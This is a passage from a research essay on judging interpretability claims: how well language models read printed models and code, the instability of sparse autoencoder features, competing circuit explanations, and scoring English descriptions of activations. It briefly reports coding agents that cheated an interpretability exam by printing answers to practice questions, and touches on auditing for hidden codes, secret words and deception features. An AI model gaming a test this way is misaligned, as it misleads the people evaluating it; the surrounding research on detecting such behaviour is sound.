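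High scores can also hide misunderstandings. In one of their examples, the original policy puts the instruction to train workers inside an extra loop, which gives it priority over everything else. The description left out this detail, and the rebuilt policy had no extra loop. The two policies still behaved identically, because at the start of the game the player can't afford or build anything that would compete with workers. If a match began with more resources, they could play differently.

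The explainer and the reconstructor are the same model, so they also share tendencies. If the explainer leaves "at least" out of its description of the driving policy, but GPT-4 always interprets "two warnings" as at least two, the rebuilt policy will be perfect and the score won't reveal the ambiguity. LINT also keeps the best of five reconstructions, while a person who reads the sentence in a manual has to settle on one meaning. Even if the reconstructor chose between "exactly two" and "at least two" at random, at least one of five attempts would be right 97% of the time (1 − 1/2⁵).

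For small policies, LINT may not distinguish between languages. A capable model would probably use the same sentence to describe the tree, the formula and the program for three warning lights, and all three would score 1. The model might also recognize "at least five of nine" in a DNF formula with 126 clauses, which few people would read to the end.

Names strongly affect how well language models understand code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs without changing what the programs did. On code with descriptive names, the quality of GPT-4o's summaries of whole classes (bundles of related functions) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On solutions to programming puzzles, which mostly use names like `a` and `n`, it fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Models also became worse at predicting a program's output, although the output doesn't depend on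 names. On the puzzle solutions, their accuracy fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. So restoring names like `position` and `velocity` in a policy would probably improve its score from a language model but worsen its score by byte count.

### Questions about a printed model

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) showed a language model explaining a learned scheduling program and picking out which features mattered in its conditions, but did not score the result. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, turned the idea into a 200-question exam. They fitted a model to artificial data, printed it as text, and had GPT-4o answer questions from the text alone. Some questions asked for the output for a given input, and others asked which inputs mattered or what input would produce a given output.

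One printed model was y = 2.98x0 + 1.97x1 + 0.03x2 + 0.01. GPT-4o could calculate outputs from it and describe the effect of each input, but it failed to work backwards from an output to an input. Singh and colleagues note that this is easier with a tree, because its leaves list the possible outputs. In Larkin and Simon's terms, this is a difference in search.

On the 157 questions that they kept back for the final test, the scores of some standard models were:

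| Printed model | Share of questions passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 69% |
| Small tree (up to 8 leaves) | 66% |
| Explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per input | 49% |
| TabPFN, a large neural network for tables | 17% |

TabPFN's low score is unsurprising, because its printout can't show what the network does. The near tie between the linear model and the tree is harder to interpret, because much of the artificial data came from linear formulas, which a linear model can print in one line and a tree can only approximate. The tree would have had the advantage on data with sharp thresholds.

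The choice of reader also changed the results. When GPT-5.4 took a version of the exam in place of GPT-4o, the scores of the boosting machine and TabPFN fell to nearly zero, while those of small trees rose. The two readers' scores still had a correlation of 0.83, so they mostly agreed on which models were easy. Part of the difference arose because GPT-4o often guessed when the text didn't contain the answer, and was sometimes right, whereas GPT-5.4 tended to decline.

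Singh and colleagues then had coding agents invent new models to predict well and pass the exam. Many beat the standard models on both counts, but partly because of how they were displayed. In eight of the ten that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agents had designed the display separately from the method of prediction. One kind predicts with a bent line but prints a single slope. If an input has no effect up to 5 and a strong effect above it, a reader who sees one average slope can easily answer questions about the printed equation, but will be wrong about the model on both sides of 5.

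Some agents cheated by making their models print the answers to the practice questions. These models did much worse on questions the agents had not seen. Bashir and colleagues had warned against using LINT as a target for a similar reason. Singh and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their scores reflect what people find interpretable.

### Whether language models rank forms as people do

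A language-model reader would be useful even if it were much better or worse than people, provided that it found the same forms easy. The closest test so far used equivalent programs. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, reused an experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. Each function came in five versions that did exactly the same thing. "Flattened" code breaks the program into pieces and adds a dispatcher that decides which piece runs next. The table shows the share of correct answers for the students and for the two most accurate models, which are small by current standards:

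| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Flattened | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Flattened, with new names | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

SmolLM3's scores put the versions in almost the same order as the students' scores. The order from DeepSeek's model differs more. That model did worst with misleading names, while the students had more trouble with flattened code. A researcher who relied on it would overestimate the harm from bad names and underestimate the harm from a confusing structure. But the students' first three scores are close together, so their exact order may be due to chance.

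Task by task, the four models trained to reason had rank correlations with the students of 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The other three models had correlations of 0.10 or less. Accuracy did not predict similarity well. The model most similar to the students got about 4% of answers right, and the most accurate model had a correlation of 0.37. The most experienced students did best with misleading names, at 55.6%, perhaps because they ignored names and followed the logic. None of the models showed this pattern, and the students' result could be due to chance because there were so few experts.

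A larger comparison is less encouraging than its headline figures suggest. Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, gave nine language models the comprehension questions that 63 people had answered about Java code, and checked whether each model understood the same code as people did. They measured agreement with F1, which combines how often an "understandable" verdict is right with how much of the understandable code it identifies. The best model scored 72.7%.

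But people had understood 57% of the cases, so a program that called everything understandable would be right 57% of the time and catch all the understandable code, giving it an F1 of 2 × 0.57 × 1 / (0.57 + 1) = 72.6%. On a measure that corrects for this, where 50% means no ability to tell the cases apart, the models scored between 47% and 59%. Rong and colleagues also found that the models agreed best with professional developers. This could have the same cause, if professionals understood more of the code. Telling a model to answer like a student did not reliably make it agree more with students.

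Other researchers have compared types of explanation instead of code. In an early attempt, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), language models reproduced most of the conclusions of one user study, but the results varied by model. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five studies and replaced the participants with 14 language models. The rank correlation with people averaged 0.65 overall, and individual models averaged between 0.31 and 0.88.

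Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. A random order of three has a positive correlation with the true order half of the time and matches it exactly one time in six, so any single result is weak evidence. In a study about teaching, 13 of 14 models had a positive correlation and eight matched people's order exactly. This is stronger evidence, but the models probably learned from much of the same text, so they aren't 14 independent tests. Two Claude models matched people's order exactly in that study and another, but each had a correlation of −0.5 in a third.

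Kenny and colleagues also explain when a model will preserve people's ranking. Let the error for a form be the model's average score minus people's. The model is certain to put two forms in the right order if

|error for form 1 − error for form 2| < |people's score for form 1 − people's score for form 2|.

Suppose people get 70% right with text and 65% with trees. A language model that is 4 points better than people with text and 10 points better with trees scores 74% and 75%, which reverses the order of text and trees. A model that is 10 points better with both would keep the order.

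This is a serious problem when comparing renderings of one policy. In most of the experiments with people, the differences between forms were too small for the researchers to detect. To get such small differences right, a language model would have to misjudge every form by almost the same amount, but models have probably read far more Python than decision trees or temporal logic. Kenny and colleagues therefore recommend using language models to compare clearly different types of explanation, and as a supplement to user studies.

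The reader may also ignore the form altogether. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a text classifier's answers on test cases, half of which the classifier had got wrong. A reader that always gave the true answer would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored over 70% after seeing only the task and the category names, apparently because they shared some of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little to their scores.

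Hiding the category names created a new problem, because the best "explanation" was then one that merely revealed which label stood for which category. In the driving example, a language model might predict that a car slows down on a wet, foggy road because cautious drivers do, without using the policy. To guard against this, researchers could use absurd policies, such as one that speeds up in fog, as Booth and colleagues did with people.

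It is no easier for language models to match people's ratings than to match their performance. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 14 language models and 216 people rated written explanations of recommendations. Some models' rankings agreed moderately with people's, but people disagreed with one another significantly more than the models did. An average over several copies of a model can therefore look much more certain than an average over people.

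People may not share a single ranking for a score to match. When Lumadjeng and colleagues asked people which form of a lending or fraud rule they would use in practice, finance and risk professionals chose the version that keeps only the direction of each effect in 57% of cases and a points-based version in 29%. AI researchers chose the same versions in 18% and 72% of cases. Both groups could read every version, answering a simple comprehension question correctly 92% to 100% of the time. Any score that ranks the versions the same way for everyone will therefore contradict the preferences of at least one group.

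None of these comparisons gave both people and language models the same policy written as a tree, a formula and a program. Researchers could do this with little extra work by reusing the highway experiment, in which people predicted the car's behavior better from a tree than from text. They would have to describe the traffic to the models in words or show them the video. They would also have to include a group of models that never sees the policy, to find out how much the models can guess without it.

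## Comparing claims about neural networks and language models

The code that runs a large language model, together with its billions of weights, is an exact rendering of the model. Nobody can read that, so researchers describe parts of the model instead, as lists of features, circuit diagrams, short programs or English sentences. Unlike the driving renderings, these descriptions usually make claims about how the network arrives at its output as well as what the output is.

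Suppose a network slows a car down when exactly one of two warnings is on. Someone might write this as "at least one warning, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These are equivalent descriptions of when the car slows down, but they conflict as accounts of what happens inside the network, because they involve different intermediate steps.

### Features, circuits, programs and sentences

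When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). The individual numbers are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A person or a language model then reads the texts in which a feature is active and writes a label for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) includes one label for percent signs that follow a number and another for adverbs of frequency such as "often".

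A circuit is a set of components and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained language models in which most weights are zero. The circuits they found for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. Removing only the circuit made performance on the task collapse, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But a sparse model and an ordinary one are different policies, so the 16-fold difference means that some networks have shorter descriptions than others, and it doesn't provide a shorter description of an ordinary network.

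Circuit tracing works on ordinary models. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In their diagram, a "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin". When they swapped that feature for a California one, the model answered "Sacramento". The features belong to a replacement model, which is trained to imitate the original using parts that people can inspect. Šekrst and Geld point out that the diagram is therefore primarily a diagram of the replacement. The "Sacramento" test reduces this problem, because the answer came from the original model.

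Other researchers extract programs from networks. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A RASP program could count the warnings in a report by selecting every position that holds a warning and counting the selected positions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that often recovers a short, readable program from a trained transformer, though so far only from small models trained on formal problems. Researchers could already translate RASP programs into transformers, but the resulting networks often have more layers than they need, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). In the 1990s, researchers also described small networks as finite-state machines, which move between a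 limited number of states as they read, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

The newest form is plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe a single activation in a few short paragraphs. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions of their activations repeatedly described the user as really a Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

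### The dictionary affects which features appear

If a network had one true list of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should both find that list. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 32,768 features. The researchers used an algorithm to pair every feature in one dictionary with its best available counterpart in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the two features pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction).

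The two autoencoders for Pythia shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30% with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose had a language model label features and then measured how well each label separated texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1, while its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary had a vague label that scored 0.56. So a clear label doesn't guarantee that another team would find the same feature. And auditors who find no feature related to deception might have found one if the dictionary had been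 trained from a different random start.

Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable results, and earlier studies that used it with smaller dictionaries found over 90% overlap.

The size of the dictionary also changes what the features mean. Suppose a network sees red, green and blue circles, squares and triangles. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, describes every object perfectly using two entries. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", also describes every object perfectly but uses only one entry per object. The training penalty for using many entries at once favours the nine-entry dictionary, although with 20 colours and 20 shapes this approach would need 400 entries instead of 40. A language designer faces the same choice with primitives, but here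 nobody makes it deliberately.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give this example and then look for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved how well the smaller dictionary reproduced the activations, which meant it had been missing them, while others made it do worse, which meant they duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

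They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary to see whether the features would break down further. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdown is rough, since the parts captured only about 55% of the variation among the features.

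Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task, but they have no method for doing so. This advice is reasonable for steering or debugging a model. But it makes a statement such as "this model represents Einstein with one feature" hard to interpret, because a different dictionary might use four features.

### Many mechanisms can fit one network

Circuits and algorithms have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the "exactly one of two" policy. The network was small enough for a computer to try nearly every explanation.

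They first listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that gives all the right answers by itself, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that agree with how the neurons behave. They found 45,543 labellings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. The test is to swap values between two runs. For example, an algorithm might slow a car down when at least one warning is on, but not both. With both warnings off, the answers to "at least one?" and "both?" are no, and the car keeps its speed. Replacing the first answer with the yes from a run with one warning on, while leaving the second at no, makes the algorithm slow the car down. If certain neurons hold the answer to "at least one?", copying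 their values from the run with one warning on into the run with none should make the network slow the car down too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both reached 100%, in a total of 159 different places in the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number but did not get rid of the problem.

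One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make identical predictions. The view seems fine when competing explanations make the same predictions in every case that matters. The tiny network has only four basic inputs, so explanations of it can hardly differ in their predictions. But a language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, and two explanations that pass the same tests may predict different behaviour on untested inputs.

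Another reply is that tiny networks are unusual. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ but think somebody would have to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The result of the swap test also depends on how researchers may look for a step inside the network. The simplest version requires each step to sit in its own group of neurons. Most researchers allow a linear mapping, in which a step can be spread over many neurons as a weighted sum. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be anything, including another neural network, then any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. This holds under fairly mild assumptions, such as that no layer loses information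 about the input.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, models with random weights reached 100% on the swap test. These models had learned nothing, so the algorithm must have come from the mapping. The mapping resembles the interpreter in the invariance theorem because a short description can depend on a long translation whose length nobody counts.

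Some tests can catch this. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names it had not been trained on, it failed. Linear mappings also tracked the model's real progress during training much more closely than flexible ones did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for keeping to linear mappings, since at that time no pretrained large language model was known to store such a step non-linearly.

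But linear mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes one that let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, by linking features that had no causal connection. More restricted mappings avoided some false matches but missed real structure in harder tasks. Anyone who reports that a model "implements" an algorithm should therefore say which mappings they allowed, how well the match held up on new inputs, and what score a random network gets.

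### Scoring a sentence about one unit

English descriptions of single units (neurons or features) look easier to check because they predict when the unit will be active. But most units are rarely active, which makes some scores almost meaningless. Suppose a network reads road reports to decide whether a car should slow down, and one of its units is active on 100 of 10,000 reports. The description "never active" would be right for 99% of the reports.

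Here are four descriptions of this invented unit. Precision is the share of the reports a description picks out that really activate the unit. Recall is the share of the activating reports that it picks out. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (correct picks) / (all picks + all activating reports).

| The unit is active when the report ... | Picks | Correct picks | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
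|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (never active) | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | – | 0% | 0 |
| mentions fog on a bridge | 20 | 20 | 99.2% | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| mentions fog | 150 | 80 | 99.1% | 53% | 80% | 0.64 |
| mentions the weather | 1,000 | 100 | 91.0% | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |

"Fog on a bridge" has the highest accuracy, although it misses 80 of the 100 activating reports, and "never active" scores just below "fog". The description that is too narrow also has the highest precision. The one that is too broad has the highest recall, and "fog" ranks first only on F1.

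In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 scores for how well a description fits a unit, using real units in vision and language models. They took the correct labels for each unit and either deleted half of them at random or added as many wrong ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of units when half of the labels were missing, and recall never fell when wrong labels were added. Yet researchers often test a description by showing people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether the description fits, which measures only recall.

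Five scores passed both tests: F1, the closely related intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation, which also uses how strongly the unit responds, worked best for finding the right description of units whose function the researchers already knew.

Even a good scoring method can favor the worse description if the sample is unrepresentative. To save money, researchers often test a description on a mixture of strongly activating inputs and random ones. Suppose we test the descriptions above on 25 reports that activate the unit and 25 random reports. Only two or three of the random reports will mention the weather, so "mentions the weather" makes very few mistakes and its F1 rises from 0.18 to about 0.96. "Mentions fog" is the better description, but it gets only about 0.89. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same kind of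 failure with correlation, which nearly always detected the wrong labels on ordinary random samples but did so for only 60% of units on mixed samples.

The sentence also doesn't specify whether reports of mist count as reports that "mention fog". Suppose 60 more reports mention mist but not fog, and 15 of them activate the unit. Counting mist raises recall from 80% to 95% and lowers precision from 53% to 45%, so the sentence's scores depend on how the reader interprets it. A tree with the test "visibility below 100 metres" would not have this problem, though it might be a worse description of the unit.

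### Turning activations into English and back

A description of a whole activation is harder to score than a description of a single unit, because nobody knows everything the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead test how well the activation can be rebuilt from its description. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. LINT similarly rebuilds a program from an English description, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use the reconstruction for training, giving the verbalizer a higher reward when the result is closer to the original activation.

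They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions have an error of 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The systems for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE is a kind of fidelity, but it compares lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

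The score doesn't require the text to be readable English, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. The descriptions stay readable because the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries of text written by Claude, and then penalize it for drifting too far from that style. To check whether the two copies had still developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in what the words mean.

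That information can still come with many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, scored usefulness and truth separately for four systems Anthropic had released for open models. A language model that saw only the description picked the real continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. But 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the open model had read. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names.

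A wrong name can help the reconstructor because it conveys that the text is about somebody's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own system, where claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the description included a particular chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. They recommend reading for themes and trusting claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Some claims that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model, which could, for example, be planning a rhyme it hasn't written yet.

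More training may not make the descriptions more truthful. When Lek and colleagues trained their own systems on three open models, false claims and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved. They also report a study by Zhang and Turner in which training from different starting points produced similar reconstruction scores but descriptions that differed in plausibility. Two descriptions can therefore score equally well on reconstruction while one misleads readers much more.

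Šekrst and Geld argue that the round trip only tests whether a description identifies an activation. "The house with the red door" may identify a house without telling anyone what goes on inside it. The best reply comes from experiments that change the description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the couplet changed accordingly. In another experiment, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of how the model would be graded, and its choices shifted as predicted.

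These experiments show that the descriptions have some causal connection to what the model does. Šekrst and Geld accept this but think it leaves open what the activation is. It could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give a certain answer, and all three would respond to the edit the same way. This objection seems right about the word "belief", but it matters less to an engineer who only wants to know which part of the prompt affected the answer.

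*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) is stricter and judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and based on it. This suits English better than a single score for the whole text, because one paragraph can contain a correct theme and three invented names.

### What an English description leaves out

A description can also mislead by omission, and the round trip does not always penalize this. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pictured as arrows pointing north, south, east and west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities. But east and west have the same average as all four directions, so the description does not improve the reconstructor's best estimate, and the verbalizer gets no reward for this useful fact. Lek and colleagues propose a reward that does count such facts. In their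 tests, it kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

What a description omits also depends on which layer it is based on, because a description of one layer does not cover information that is only in another. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and versions of it that others had trained to keep a secret word. For some words, such as "ship" and "moon", descriptions of an earlier layer revealed the secret more reliably than descriptions of the layer used in training.

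They also followed the descriptions through 500 rounds of training. Scores on every test of usefulness improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to the reconstructor may replace those that help an auditor.

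Rewarding true claims does not fully solve this. When Bazzani and Mossing used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, because a vague claim is rarely false. They got better results by adding the reward only for the last 50 rounds. Truth and completeness therefore need separate scores, just as precision and recall do for a single unit.

Finally, a description may add nothing to what the reader already has. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, a language model could do just as well with the original input as with a description of the activations. Activation oracles, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025) as a general-purpose tool for answering English questions about activations, have a related weakness. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can work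 out roughly what the text was and answer from that. Its answer would then appear to describe the model's internal state but would be based only on the reconstructed prompt.

Descriptions of a model's activations should be compared with what a reader can infer from the text alone, and the result depends on the reader. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language, a blogger's age or a book's period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions had less to add. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools, including these descriptions, gave no advantage over the transcript in predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

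### A tree against a sentence

Suppose two teams study the network that reads road reports. The first team announces that a decision tree with seven tests agrees with the network on 95% of cases. The second announces that "this unit is active when the report mentions fog". Both say that they have made the network more interpretable, and a manager wants to know which team has done better. Before anyone can answer, the teams need to fill in a table like this one, in which all the details are invented:

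| | The tree | The sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Whether the car slows down | When one unit is active |
| Language and primitives | Tests on visibility, road surface and a "hazard score" | English, with mist not counted as fog |
| Size | Seven tests, plus whatever computes the hazard score | Nine words, plus the method that picked out the unit |
| Fidelity | 95% agreement, F1 of 0.44 for slowing down | 99.1% agreement, F1 of 0.64 |
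| Inputs tested | 10,000 ordinary reports | The same 10,000 reports |
| Reader | Safety engineers | Interpretability researchers |
| Task | Predict the car's action | Find out what the unit responds to |

The hazard score, like the nearest-car primitive, could hide most of the computation. If another neural network produces the score, a reader can't apply the tree by hand.

The 95% needs the most explanation. Suppose the network slows the car down on 500 of the 10,000 reports. A rule that never slows down would also agree with the network 95% of the time. The tree slows down on 400 reports and agrees with the network on 200 of them, so it slows down on 200 reports where the network doesn't and fails to slow down on 300 where the network does. Its F1 for slowing down is 2 × 200 / (400 + 500) = 0.44. The tree is better than the rule that never slows down, but the 95% doesn't show how much better.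 The tree's 500 mistakes could also include all 150 reports that mention fog.

The sentence's score of 0.64 is about a unit and the 0.44 is about the car, so the higher number doesn't show that the sentence is better. Someone can know exactly when the unit is active without knowing what the network does with it. The second team could find out by switching the unit off in the 100 reports that activate it and counting how often the car's action changes. If it changes in 90 of them, the engineers can learn something important about fog from the sentence, but if it changes in only three, the sentence may be accurate and still be almost no use to them.

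To compare the two claims, the teams need a task that both could help with, such as predicting whether the car will still slow down after someone deletes the fog from a report. They could give one group of engineers the tree, another the sentence and the result of switching the unit off, and a third only the reports. All three groups would answer the same questions about the same reports, with enough foggy ones to affect the scores. The third group's score shows how well people can guess from the reports alone. If that group gets 85% right and the other two get 86%, the engineers have learned very little from either description.
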